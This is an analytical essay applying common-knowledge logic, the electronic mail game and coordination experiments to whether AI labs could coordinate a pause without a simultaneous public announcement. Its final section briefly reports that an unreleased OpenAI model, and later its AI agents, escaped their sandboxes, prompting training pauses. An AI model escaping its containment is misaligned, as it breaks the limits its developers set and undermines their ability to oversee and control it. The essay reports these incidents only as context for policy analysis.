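Theorem 9 limits what messages can bring about, but not what their absence can, and this exception is more useful for a pause than for an attack. Halpern and Moses describe two processors with perfectly synchronized clocks that send each other an "OK" at every tick. Each continues only if all the earlier OKs have reached it on time. If one doesn't arrive on time, the processor that should have received it stops sending, and the other has detected this by the next tick. The breakdown is then ε-common knowledge, with ε equal to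 one tick, even though any message may get lost.

Two labs could use the same rule if they first agreed to continue only while the OKs kept coming. Whenever one stopped, the other would then stop within a tick. Either lab could start the pause deliberately by not sending its OK, but both would have to accept some accidental pauses.

Asynchronous channels are better than unreliable ones because they deliver every message eventually. Anyone who receives a message knows that everyone else has it or will get it, so the message becomes eventual common knowledge. Generals with a slow but unstoppable messenger could therefore guarantee that if A attacks, B will attack some day, but they could not limit how much later. By Theorem 11, if φ would not be ε-common knowledge at a given time had no messages arrived until ε after that time, then no messages can make φ ε-common knowledge at that time. This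 holds for every ε, so an asynchronous channel cannot guarantee that two parties will act even within a century of each other.

### Acting as if something were common knowledge

Halpern and Moses also point out that people often treat a fact as common knowledge when, strictly speaking, it is not, and that this can be safe. They propose *internal knowledge consistency* as the test for when this is safe.

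A rule tells each agent what to believe, given the agent's history, and these beliefs may be false in some runs. The rule passes the test if there is a smaller set of runs in which all the beliefs are true and every history that an agent could have in the full system still occurs. An agent who follows the rule will then never come across anything that contradicts it.

The muddy children can safely treat their father's remark as common knowledge by this test. The smaller set contains the runs in which they all take in his words at exactly the same instant, and no child will ever find out that they did not. R2 and D2 also pass if they immediately treat their message as common knowledge. Their smaller set contains the runs in which the message arrives instantly.

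However, the test checks only whether an agent's evidence could contradict a belief, not whether acting on the belief would turn out well. Suppose that A sends one message, B never replies, and neither can see what the other does. A could believe that all messages arrive, and nothing in his history would ever contradict him, even on the night when the enemy catches the messenger and A attacks alone. People at a press conference can reasonably act as if they had common knowledge, partly because they will never notice the tiny differences in timing and partly because those differences do no harm. Internal knowledge consistency covers only the first reason.

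Gonczarowski and Moses raise a different concern about this "as if" reasoning. They argue that it is unclear how far it applies, because slight uncertainty about timing sometimes has large and surprising effects. They mention a result by Steiner and Stewart in which undated messages can *prevent* people from reaching something close to common knowledge of a fact, even though the same people would have reached it without any communication.

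### Common knowledge between a sender and a receiver

Gonczarowski and Moses prefer to change the definition of common knowledge. The usual definition is about what everyone knows at a single moment, while theirs is about what each person knows when an event chosen for that person happens. Each person must notice their own event, such as posting or opening a letter, but the events can happen at different times.

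Suppose Alice sends Bob a letter. For φ to be common knowledge between Alice as she sends it and Bob as he receives it, the letter must be both sent and received, Alice must know φ when she sends it, and Bob must know φ when he receives it. Alice must also know, when she sends it, that Bob will know φ when he receives it. Bob must know, when he receives it, that Alice knew φ when she sent it, and so on without end. φ becomes common knowledge for Alice when she sends the letter and for Bob when he receives it, so there is no single moment at which it becomes common knowledge for both.

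One of their examples is a note sent by carrier pigeon, which takes between seven and eight hours to arrive. If pigeons always arrive, the note's contents are common knowledge between the sender as she releases the pigeon and the receiver as it lands. A more extreme example comes from the film *Back to the Future Part II*, in which a man receives a letter his friend posted seventy years earlier. The friend has been dead for decades when it arrives, yet its contents are common knowledge between the friend as he posts it and the man as he receives it.

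Events co-occur if, in every possible history, either all of them happen, possibly at different times, or none of them do. Theorem 3 of *Common Knowledge, Regained* applies to a group with one event for each member, and to a fact φ that must be true if a particular one of these events happens. By the theorem, the events co-occur if and only if, whenever any of them happens, φ is common knowledge among the members at their respective events.

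If the events co-occur, anyone whose event happens can infer that all the others happen too, and therefore that φ is true. They can also infer that everyone else can work this out. Conversely, the definition requires all the events to happen, so an event that could happen without the rest would not bring common knowledge. Sending and receiving a letter co-occur exactly when the letter is certain to arrive, however long it takes.

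The main illustration is another story about generals. Two of them want to attack a city together at sundown if conditions are right. Each has to start preparing at least an hour earlier, and preparing for nothing is wasteful. At about noon, one general learns whether conditions will be right and sends an emissary to tell the other. The emissary is certain to arrive but may take from one to two hours. The generals have no proper clocks and can recognise only sunrise, noon and sundown.

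By the usual definition, the generals do not have common knowledge before sundown that conditions are right, and by then it is too late to prepare. But they can still be ready in time if the first general starts preparing when she sends the emissary and the second starts when the emissary arrives. At those two moments they have common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are right and that both will be ready in time. The attack itself is still simultaneous, because both can see the sun go down.

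Gonczarowski and Moses admit that nobody needs an elaborate theory to find this plan. They apply the theory to a large family of similar games, in which the best plan can be much harder to spot. In one of the simpler games, General A has to attack by period 49 and General B by period 99, and A's messages take 50 or 51 periods to arrive. If A learns at the start that conditions are right, A can send the news at once and safely attack. B won't hear until after A's deadline, but the message is certain to arrive in time for B to attack too.

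Other games in the family require two messages, and in some of them the second replies to the first. If a failed attack is infinitely bad, the best rule in all of them is for each general to attack as soon as it is common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are right and that both generals' events come early enough for them to meet their deadlines.

If labs were in this position, one could safely stop before another had heard about it, as long as the first was certain that its message would arrive and that the other would stop soon enough in response.

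### Whether the new definition solves the problem

The new version arguably just gives the name "common knowledge" to something weaker. The 1990 theorems all still hold, and people who have to act at exactly the same instant still need the original kind. Eventual common knowledge already allowed members to know things at different times, but the new version also specifies the events at which they know them, so one can reason about whether each event comes before a deadline.

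There are two better reasons to call the new version common knowledge. The first is that it has some of the same consequences. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then those estimates must be equal. No finite level of knowledge guarantees this, but Gonczarowski and Moses prove that their version does. The second reason is that their version still cannot be achieved over an unreliable channel, where a general's message may never arrive. They think no state of knowledge that could arise there should count as common knowledge, because the consequences of common knowledge do not hold there either.

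The new definition doesn't help, though, with uncertainty unrelated to time. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, discuss a puzzle of this kind by the philosopher Harvey Lederman. Roman and Columba are on a game show, in full view of each other. The hosts bring out a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with one with a 300 cm mast. If both players press a button and the second mast is taller, they win $1,000 each. A player who presses alone loses $100.

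Anyone can see that the second mast is taller, so it seems obvious that Roman and Columba should press, but nobody can judge a height exactly. Suppose the margin of error is 10 cm and the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. He cannot rule out that it looks 290 cm tall to Columba. If it did, she could not rule out that it looked 280 cm tall to him. After twenty steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. This argument does not depend on when anyone learns anything, and where knowledge does not change over time, Gonczarowski and Moses's definition is the same as the old one.

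Bozdag and Roy's solution goes back to David Lewis's original account, which was about reasons to believe rather than knowledge. The group needs a shared situation that gives each member reason to believe that the situation holds, that the others have the same reason to believe it holds, and that φ is true. If the members also share standards of reasoning, they have reason to believe φ, reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it, and so on. Someone can have a good reason to believe φ without being able to rule out that φ is false, so the chain of ever shorter masts doesn't prevent the group from having these reasons.

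Bozdag and Roy offer this as an account of what it means for something to be public. Their example of a public fact involves only two people, and their reasoning doesn't depend on an outside audience. The contents of a confidential letter that named all its recipients would also be public in this sense if each recipient had good reason to think the others had read it.

### Belief at the time of acting

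In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) independently arrived at an idea close to Gonczarowski and Moses's. They use another story about generals to argue that people can act together without *common belief*, which is like common knowledge except that the beliefs may be false. The opposite view had been widespread for over 25 years.

General Y is on a hill above an enemy that she is too weak to defeat. She has to leave, but she knows that General Z will arrive at noon the next day, so she sets traps to block the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell him about them. At 11:30 the next morning, Y receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z. Z arrives at noon, hears about the traps, and attacks and defeats the trapped enemy. The two generals have clearly won the battle together. But Z doesn't know that the enemy is there until noon, and from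 11:30 Y believes that he will never come, so they never have a common belief.

The generals did have *action-stamped common belief*. Each general, when acting, believed that the other would do their part or had already done it. Each also believed that the other would believe this when acting, and so on. Friedenberg and Halpern prove that a group has this state exactly when every member who takes part in the plan believes, when acting, that everyone does what the plan requires of them. Their beliefs before or after acting don't matter. If all members have to act simultaneously, action-stamped common belief reduces to ordinary common belief.

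The group does not have to be fixed in advance either. The first firefighters at a burning building can start work without knowing who else will come. Similarly, a pause could begin with two labs, and others could join later.

Friedenberg and Halpern distinguish joint action from lucky coincidence with the story of two incompetent bank robbers, each of whom knows about only half of the bank's security systems. They happen to break in on the same day, and each unknowingly disables the systems the other doesn't know about. Similarly, two labs that stopped work in the same week for unrelated reasons would not be carrying out a coordinated pause.

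Friedenberg and Halpern's definition differs from Gonczarowski and Moses's mainly in that it allows beliefs to be wrong. If General A attacks because he firmly believes his messenger will get through, he satisfies Friedenberg and Halpern's condition even if the enemy catches the messenger. Gonczarowski and Moses point out that action-stamped common belief can hold in the "electronic mail game", a well-known version of the generals' problem in which emails may get lost, whereas the common knowledge they define cannot.

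Labs would probably have to rely on belief rather than knowledge. Suppose a lab stops on Monday, convinced that its rivals will stop by Friday. It is taking part in a joint pause in Friedenberg and Halpern's sense as long as its rivals, when their turn comes, are convinced that everyone else does their part. But that definition doesn't guarantee that the lab is right about Friday. To guarantee that, the lab's stopping and its rivals' stopping would have to co-occur, meaning that neither happens without the other.

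### Public posts and private dated messages

The table shows which states each kind of channel can produce. "Eventual" also covers common knowledge as Gonczarowski and Moses define it, because the entries for both are the same. "No" means that the state can arise only if it would have arisen without messages.

| Channel | Example | Common knowledge | ε-common knowledge | Timestamped | Eventual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
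| Messages may get lost | A public post or private email that a rival may never see | No | No | No | No |
| Messages always arrive, with no limit on the delay | A post or email that every lab will see sooner or later | No | No | No | Yes |
| Known limit on the delay, no date | An undated post or email that every lab is certain to see within a day | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Known limit, dated, clocks nearly agree | A dated public post, or a dated private agreement, that every lab is certain to see within a day | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
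| Known limit, dated, perfect shared clock | The same post or agreement, in a model that counts time only in days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every row of the table includes both public and private messages, because the kind of common knowledge a message can create depends on whether it is certain to arrive, how long it can take and whether it has a date, not on who else can read it.

*Common Knowledge in Interaction Structures* also supports this. Its model has no clocks, and a message reaches all its recipients simultaneously. A group can then gain common knowledge of a simple fact only if someone sends a message about it to the whole group, with or without outsiders. If delivery has no time limit, even a group message does no more than a separate message to each member. With a shared clock and a limit on delays, separate dated messages are enough to create common knowledge, as in Ben-Zvi's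 example of the two newspapers.

A live announcement has a smaller window than an email, because everyone watching a press conference hears it within a few seconds, whereas people may take hours to open an email. If labs had to react to the news within a minute of each other, only the press conference would work of the two. But a private video call has just as small a window. And if the message names a date for stopping, the window depends on how closely the labs' clocks agree, so an email sent well in advance would work as well as a press conference or a call.

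A better argument for publicity starts from the fact that all these results assume the properties of the channel are themselves common knowledge. Besides actually seeing the message within a day, the labs must all know that they all will, and so on. If the heads of several leading labs jointly announced a pause, the news would be everywhere within hours, and everyone in the industry would expect everyone else to have seen it, whereas an email might end up in a spam folder. Publicity could therefore move a message from the top row of the table to the fourth. This is an advantage over careless private communication, but labs that wanted to could arrange a more dependable private channel.

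Premise 3 of the argument for a simultaneous announcement was that messages cannot create common knowledge over unreliable or asynchronous channels. Over unreliable channels, messages cannot create even the weakest of these states. The premise is also true of asynchronous channels, but it matters less there because labs could still guarantee that if one stopped, the others would stop eventually. A lab might not be willing to wait that long, though.

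The argument now depends mostly on premise 4, that the labs' private contacts are of one of these kinds, which would put them in the top two rows. But a dated agreement that every lab is certain to read within a day belongs in the fourth row, with the public post.

Premise 5, that a simultaneous public announcement creates common knowledge, depends on which kind of common knowledge is required. In the strict sense, with time measured precisely, neither the announcement nor the private agreement creates it. If ε-common or timestamped common knowledge is enough, both succeed. When messages are certain to arrive within a known time limit, the two get the same result in every column of the table. A defender of the argument would have to show that private messages between labs cannot be made dependable, or that an announcement does something other than spread knowledge, such as making it embarrassing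 to back out.

Premise 5 is also weak because an announcement makes common knowledge only of what the labs have said. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) includes a theorem about two agents who have to agree on a value, 0 or 1. One agent makes a choice, which can become common knowledge only if her strategy, the rule by which she chooses, is already common knowledge. Similarly, a lab that announces a pause cannot make it common knowledge that it will stop unless it was already common knowledge that the lab keeps promises of that kind.

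## When near-certainty is enough

The Halpern–Moses theorem is about guaranteed coordination. The generals' rules must never let one of them attack alone, so it makes no difference whether the enemy catches half of all messengers or one in a million. Few business decisions come with a guarantee, and a lab that was 99% sure its rivals would pause might well think that was enough. It then matters how sure a lab has to be and whether messages can make it that sure.

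### The pausing game

Suppose two labs each choose whether to pause or continue. If both pause, each gains *b*. A lab that pauses alone loses *c*. A lab that continues gets 0, whatever the other does.

If a lab thinks the other will pause with probability *p*, it expects *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* from pausing. This is at least as good as continuing when

*p* ≥ *c*/(*b* + *c*)

The lab has to be 50% sure if *c* equals *b*, and 90% sure if *c* is nine times *b*. The required confidence reaches 100% only if pausing alone is infinitely bad, which the generals' problem in effect assumes.

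This game is a stag hunt. Both labs pausing is an equilibrium, and so is both continuing, because in either case neither lab would do better by changing only its own choice. The game leaves out anything a lab might gain by racing ahead of a paused rival, and real labs' payoffs may be quite different.

### One email and no reply

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a pause is worthwhile, and only lab A finds out whether it is, perhaps from tests on its own models. If a pause isn't worthwhile, a lab that pauses loses *c* whatever the other lab does. If it is, A sends B one email, which has a 1% chance of going missing, and B does not reply. A pauses when it sends the email, and B pauses if the email arrives.

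Both labs have good reason to follow this plan. B knows that A pauses whenever it sends the email, so if the email arrives, B is certain that it won't be pausing alone. A is 99% sure that the email will arrive, so it expects 0.99*b* − 0.01*c* from pausing, which is positive as long as *c* is less than 99 times *b*. The plan doesn't contradict the theorem, because A pauses alone one time in a hundred.

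With five labs, A can be slightly less sure that everyone gets the message. It has to email four others, and if each email has a separate 1% chance of going missing, A can be about 96% sure (0.99⁴) that all four arrive. If the pause is worthwhile only when all five labs take part, A will pause unless *c* is more than about 24 times *b*.

Unreliable rivals would be a much bigger problem than unreliable email. If each of the four independently had a 10% chance of not pausing, A could be only 66% sure that all four would pause, and it would not pause if *c* were twice *b* or more.

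### The electronic mail game

If B automatically confirms that the email arrived, cooperation can become impossible, as Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. The version of the game here has the payoffs of the pausing game and otherwise follows the one in Harvey Lederman's *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017).

As before, A's computer emails B's if a pause is worthwhile. But now each computer automatically answers every message it receives, so confirmations go back and forth until one is lost. Each message has a probability *e* of being lost. If *e* is 1%, an average of 99 messages arrive before that happens. Each lab then sees how many messages its own computer sent and decides whether to pause.

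Suppose A's latest message has had no answer. Either that message went missing, which had probability *e*, or it arrived and B's answer went missing, which had probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The probability that A's own message was the one lost is therefore

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*)

When *e* is 1%, this is 50.25%. It is more than half however reliable the network is. This is because a message must have been lost for the exchange to stop, and A's message was the first that could have been lost.

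If *c* is at least *b*, a lab needs to be at least 50% sure that the other will pause, and cooperation unravels:

1. If B has received nothing, it thinks that a pause is probably not worthwhile, so it continues.
2. If A has sent one message and had no answer, it thinks B has probably received nothing. In that case B will continue, so A continues.
3. If B has sent one answer and heard nothing more, it thinks its answer has probably gone missing. In that case A has had no answer and will continue, so B continues.

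The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. Even after fifty messages have arrived in each direction, neither lab pauses, although each knows that a pause is worthwhile, knows that the other knows this, and so on for dozens of levels. In one way this is worse than the generals' problem, because either lab would pause without a guarantee if it were confident enough that the other would pause too.

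If A expects an automatic reply and doesn't get one, it becomes less sure that its email arrived. With the single email, A expects no reply, so it learns nothing from silence and remains 99% sure.

The table shows whether a joint pause is possible in equilibrium when each message has a 1% chance of going missing.

| Cost of pausing alone | How sure a lab must be | Two labs, automatic confirmations | Two labs, one email | Five labs, one email to each of the others |
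|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of *b* | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal to *b* | 50% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 9 times *b* | 90% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 30 times *b* | 97% | No | Yes | No |
| 100 times *b* | Just over 99% | No | No | No |

### Common p-belief

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines a weaker form of common knowledge that explains why one email can do more than a hundred confirmations. A fact is *common p-belief* when every member of a group is at least *p* sure of it, every member is at least *p* sure that they all are, and so on without end. This lowers the confidence required at every level but keeps all the levels. A hundred confirmations, by contrast, give the labs complete certainty at many levels but do not establish the levels above them.

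In the plan with one email, whenever the email arrives, B is certain that it has and A is 99% sure, so both labs believe it with at least 99% probability. Each can work this out about the other, so they also believe with at least 99% probability that they both believe it, and the same reasoning applies at every further level. It is therefore common 0.99-belief that a pause is worthwhile.

With automatic confirmations, this never becomes common p-belief for any *p* of 50% or more. A lab whose message has had no answer thinks the message was probably lost, so it is less than 50% sure that the other lab has reached the next level of belief.

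Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, give a general result that follows from Monderer and Samet's work. It applies to games with finitely many players and options, and to equilibria in which each player would do strictly worse by switching. If such an equilibrium exists when the payoffs are common knowledge, it is still an equilibrium when they are common p-belief for some *p* below 100%. In the pausing game, a *p* of at least *c*/(*b* + *c*) is enough.

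None of this requires a public announcement. A private email that every lab is 99% sure to read creates common 0.99-belief. A public announcement might raise *p*. If *c* were 200 times *b*, each lab would have to be 99.5% sure, so the email would fail, but an announcement 99.9% certain to reach everyone would succeed. An announcement might also make the labs more confident that their rivals would keep their word, which would probably matter more than the difference between 99% and 99.9% delivery.

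### When confirmations help

Morris and Shin think the generals would be "exceptionally foolish" to rely on endless automatic confirmations. They point out that the unravelling depends on two features. One is that neither side can commit in advance. If the labs could bind themselves before sending any messages, A could promise to pause whenever it sent the first message, even if it got no reply, and the labs would nearly always succeed.

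The other feature is that only the lab that pauses alone loses. Suppose the lab that continued also lost *c*, perhaps because a failed pause discredited both companies. Each lab would then need to be only *c*/(*b* + 2*c*) sure that the other would pause, which is less than 50% however large *c* is. A joint pause is then possible under any system of messages, as long as it was likely enough from the start that a pause would be worthwhile. If that was 99% likely and *c* was nine times *b*, there would be an equilibrium in which both labs paused at least 90% of the time.

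A limit on the number of messages also prevents the unravelling. Suppose B replies once and neither lab writes again. B pauses if it gets the email, and A pauses if it gets the reply. B does not expect an answer, so it stays 99% sure that its reply arrived. Once A gets the reply, it is certain that B is pausing. But both messages have to arrive, so both labs pause 98% of the time instead of 99%. If they required ten messages, both would pause about 90% of the time.

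In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) make the messages voluntary and costly. Their game has several equilibria, including one in which the players ignore messages and another in which they send a single message and cooperate whenever it arrives. So people who can choose how to communicate may still fail to cooperate, but they don't have to.

De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial long communication in the multiplayer electronic mail game*, finds that making more confirmations available lowers the chance of joint action with two players, but with many players it can raise that chance or make joint action possible where it was not before. This can happen in equilibria where each player needs only a few of the available confirmations before acting. Public meetings may not help if some players are always missing. According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's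 result still holds when more than two players meet publicly but never all together.

Another solution is for a third party to tell everyone. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator sends the news to both players, and they can cooperate if the chance of a message going missing is low enough, given their payoffs. If an outside testing body emailed two labs and each email had an independent 1% chance of going missing, a lab that got its email would be 99% sure that the other had too.

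A mediator might also help when labs are unsure whether a pause is worthwhile, even if all their messages arrive. Morris and Shin describe a model by Carlsson and van Damme, now called a *global game*, in which each player has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of acting together. These small errors have the same effect as the automatic confirmations. For example, each lab might use its own tests to judge whether AI had become dangerous enough for a pause. A lab whose results were only just alarming enough would know that its rival's might fall just short. It would therefore want to see worse results before pausing, and so would its rival, which would give both a reason to wait for worse results still. Sharing one set of test results would remove this particular doubt.

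### Who starts first, and how far to slow down

Morris and Shin also show that tiny delays can prevent self-interested players from cooperating, even when messages always arrive. Suppose that, as with R2 and D2, lab A sends lab B one undated message, which arrives either instantly or after ε seconds, with equal probability. Each lab gains *b* for every second that both are paused and loses *c*, which is greater than *b*, for every second it is paused alone. Neither lab can see what the other is doing.

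If B plans to pause *y* seconds after it gets the message, B will start either *y* or *y* + ε seconds after A sent the message. A has no reason to risk pausing alone, so it waits until *y* + ε seconds after sending. If A plans to pause *x* seconds after sending the message, B cannot be sure that A has started until *x* seconds after receiving it, so B waits until then. The plans are in equilibrium only if *x* = *y* + ε and *y* = *x*, which is impossible. So neither lab ever pauses, even if ε is a millisecond.

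ε-common knowledge therefore lets labs start within ε of each other only if they can be relied on to follow the plan. If each would rather start second, they need something more, such as a dated message and a shared clock. This is a good argument for naming a date, but a private message can name one too.

A halt is also easier to coordinate than a slowdown that varies with the danger. In Morris and Shin's example, two generals meet every weekend somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. The bar is better in dry weather and the restaurant in wet. One general can see the weather, while the other has a forecast that is wrong with a small probability, say 1%. Each wants to be close to the other, and each also benefits when the *other* is nearer the right end for the weather, so each chooses his spot based only on where he expects the other to be.

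Suppose the general with the forecast chooses spots 100 metres apart for dry and wet forecasts. The local general, allowing for the 1% chance of error in either case, will choose spots 98 metres apart for dry and wet weather. The other general will then choose spots only 98% as far apart, and so on. The only equilibria are those in which both go to the same spot whatever the weather, even though the weather is common 0.99-belief.

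Labs that were pacing would be in a similar position if each benefited from its rivals' caution but otherwise wanted only to match their speed. They could not adjust their speed to the level of danger unless that level was common knowledge. A choice between pausing and continuing avoids this problem because it has only two options.

### What people do in experiments

People often cooperate without any communication. In *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game* (2019), Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues had people play a series of stag hunts for money. With no time limit, 52% chose to cooperate, and under time pressure 63% did.

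Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, tested how much it matters what people know about each other's knowledge. The study included four experiments and 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one scenario, described in APS's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, participants imagined they were bakers. They could bake dinner rolls for a small profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would do so only if the price of hot dogs was high enough.

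| How the baker and butcher heard the price | Bakers who chose hot dog buns |
|---|---|
| A messenger told only the baker | About 10% |
| A messenger told both, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew | Just under half |
| A messenger told both, and the butcher also knew that the baker would hear, but not that the baker knew the butcher had heard | Just under half |
| A loudspeaker announced it to both | About 90% |

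The large difference between the messenger and loudspeaker results is some of the best evidence that a public announcement would help labs start a pause. But nearly half of the bakers took the risk based only on private messages, and an extra level of knowledge made little difference.

Other experiments suggest people are too ready to cooperate after private messages. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, devised a game with the same structure as the electronic mail game but no messages. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They can meet in the canteen if both arrive before 9:00. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go to their offices. Choosing different places carries a large penalty, up to 921 times the smallest penalty in the game.

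Someone who arrives at 8:50 should go to the office, because the other person is as likely to arrive at 9:00 as at 8:40. Someone who arrives at 8:40 should therefore go to the office too, because the other person may arrive at 8:50 and go to the office. The same argument works for every earlier time, so nobody should ever go to the canteen.

The 802 participants did not play this way. They tried to meet in the canteen even when they had only the shallowest knowledge of what the other player knew, and they kept trying after heavy penalties. The 680 online participants played up to ten rounds and could lose part of a $10 bonus, while the 122 students played 30 rounds for no money. The results suggest that two labs might mistake a few private assurances for a firm agreement, and one might end up pausing alone, though executives with a company at stake would presumably be more careful. Bolander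 and colleagues also note that in an earlier experiment on cooperation in a market, people's willingness to cooperate did not track the payoffs. The threshold *c*/(*b* + *c*) is therefore a better guide to what a lab should do than to what it will do.

De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, asked people about the characters in short stories. In one, two neighbours, Edward and Sally, either see a car crash together or find out separately that the other knows about it. The 60 participants rated how certain Edward was of various statements. When they read that the neighbours saw the crash together, their average rating was 88% for the crash itself and fell only to 73% for a statement with six levels of knowledge about knowledge.

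The participants also considered a statement with 18 levels, which nobody could follow. When the event was public, 63% thought the statement was true of Edward and Sally. When only one of the two knew that the other knew, the statement was false, but 23% still thought it was true. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons instead, and the figures were 90% for a public event and 18% for one that the characters saw without seeing each other. People seem to recognise common knowledge without working through the levels, but some also see it where it doesn't exist. Two of the researchers made a similar mistake when they designed the second study, crediting characters with a level of knowledge they didn't have.

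The same group has found that common knowledge affects how people feel. In a study that APS describes, people had to sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" to judges on a video feed. They were much more embarrassed if they believed the judges knew that the singer could see them. This gives some support to the idea that a public promise is harder to break than a private one, though singing for judges is very different from breaking a corporate commitment.

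### Lederman's argument about rationality

Lederman cites several experiments in which people cooperate after only a few messages in games like Rubinstein's, and he thinks this is quite reasonable. He imagines generals who have exchanged seventeen messages telling their queen that they "just weren't ready to attack". He thinks the mistake is the models' assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge.

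In Lederman's version of the generals' problem, a general is rational if he attacks only when he believes the other will too. Lederman proves that if the generals commonly believe that both are rational and that each is aware of his own decision, they can attack only if they commonly believe that they are attacking. This no longer follows if they believe in each other's rationality only up to some finite level, however high. For example, each might suspect that the other is a fanatic who would attack regardless, or suspect that the other suspects this of him.

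Lederman also gives an example for the electronic mail game. In terms of the pausing game, *c* is twice *b*, so a lab must be two-thirds sure that the other will pause, and one message in ten is lost. B has received one message, answered automatically, and heard nothing since. According to step 3 of the unravelling, B should continue.

But suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is over-eager and will pause after sending a single message, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Otherwise, A will pause only if B's answer arrived, which has a 47% chance. B can then be 79% sure that A will pause (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.47), so it is rational for B to pause. A more cautious lab that thinks it may be dealing with a lab like B can then pause after two messages. The over-eager lab doesn't have to exist. In Lederman's model, two labs can pause together even if both are rational and each is certain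 that the other is, because A is not certain that B is certain of A's rationality.

One objection is that people who cooperate in these games are making a mistake. Lederman answers that people do the same in many everyday situations, and that a theory which called all of it irrational would not be much use for explaining what people do. A second objection is that people really do have common belief after several messages. Lederman accepts that some may think so, but a general could admit that he has no common belief and still reason that anyone who has received three messages will surely attack. A critic could also stipulate that the generals' rationality is common knowledge. Lederman agrees that the generals would then be unable to coordinate an attack, but he sees no paradox, since real people don't have common knowledge of each other's rationality.

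The philosopher Richmond Thomason defends common knowledge and similar shared attitudes against Lederman. He notes that Lederman concentrates on practical decisions rather than on what people take for granted in conversation. Thomason also treats the worry that people rarely meet the conditions for common knowledge as a form of scepticism that needs a philosophical answer rather than a technical one. Lederman argues that people in the loudspeaker experiments may be responding to publicity in an ordinary, informal sense, so the results need not count against him. He knows of no study that separates this kind of publicity from common knowledge as theorists define it.

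Lederman's argument doesn't contradict the Halpern–Moses theorem, which is about rules that guarantee a joint attack. But the argument does weaken premise 2 of the case for a simultaneous announcement, that labs need common knowledge to pause together. Labs need it only if they insist on a guarantee instead of acting on a good chance. Gonczarowski and Moses likewise replace their own version of common knowledge with a form of common p-belief when the possible losses are finite.

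Doubts about rationality can also make a pause harder. If B thought there was a 60% chance that A would never pause, no number of messages would persuade B to pause. Lederman shows that cooperation is possible without common knowledge, not that it is likely. In a companion paper, *Uncommon Knowledge*, he explains everyday cooperation by people's experience of what others have done in similar situations. Labs have little experience of pausing together, so they would have to rely more on what their rivals tell them.

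## How much timing matters to a lab that pauses

In the pausing game, a lab that paused alone lost a fixed amount, *c*. A real lab could go back to work after a few days if it saw that nobody had joined it, so its loss would depend on how long it stayed paused alone.

A lab that pauses alone for a day loses roughly a day's progress. A pause lasts for weeks or months, and the lab can end it whenever it likes, whereas an attack is over within hours and can't be undone. This difference matters for premise 1, that each lab will pause only if it is sure that the others pause at the same time.

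### Nine hours in ninety days

Suppose two labs agree to pause for 90 days, but one starts nine hours after the other. (Four lab heads took nine hours to endorse slower development, one after another, on 12 September 2026.) The late lab gains nine hours of work, which is about 0.4% of the 2,160-hour pause. By contrast, a general who was nine hours late for a dawn attack would find the other division already destroyed.

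A lab that stops nine hours after the other keeps those extra hours of work as a lead only if both labs resume at the same moment. If each lab pauses for 90 days from when it stopped, the late lab also resumes nine hours later, and the other catches up.

If the other lab never stops at all, the lab that paused loses

rate of loss per day × (days until it notices + days until it is working again)

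For example, a lab that needs a week to notice that it has paused alone and three days to restart loses ten days of progress, a ninth of what it would lose by staying paused for the full 90 days.

Being able to quit also lowers the confidence a lab needs before it starts a pause. One lab in the pausing game had to be 90% sure that its rival would pause too, because by pausing alone it would lose nine times *b*, its gain from a joint pause. If that is its loss over the full 90 days, but it can resume work after ten, its possible loss falls to *b* and it has to be only 50% sure. If it can resume after three days, it has to be only 23% sure.

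Labs have already stopped some of their work without waiting for their rivals. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. In September, after another escape, OpenAI paused training again, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Forced pauses and a cancelled release have cost OpenAI weeks to months, by the reckoning of Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

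Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, and that it might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Its shares, which had started trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, but it counts somewhat against the idea that investors always punish the first lab to stop.

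These pauses were much narrower than a halt to all development, so they may have slowed the labs only a little. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a six-week delay to one pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the lab's other research carries on. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true setback is slightly longer. On the model's figures, a lab loses about one day of progress for every two or three weeks it delays the run, whereas it would lose a day of progress for each day it stopped all research.

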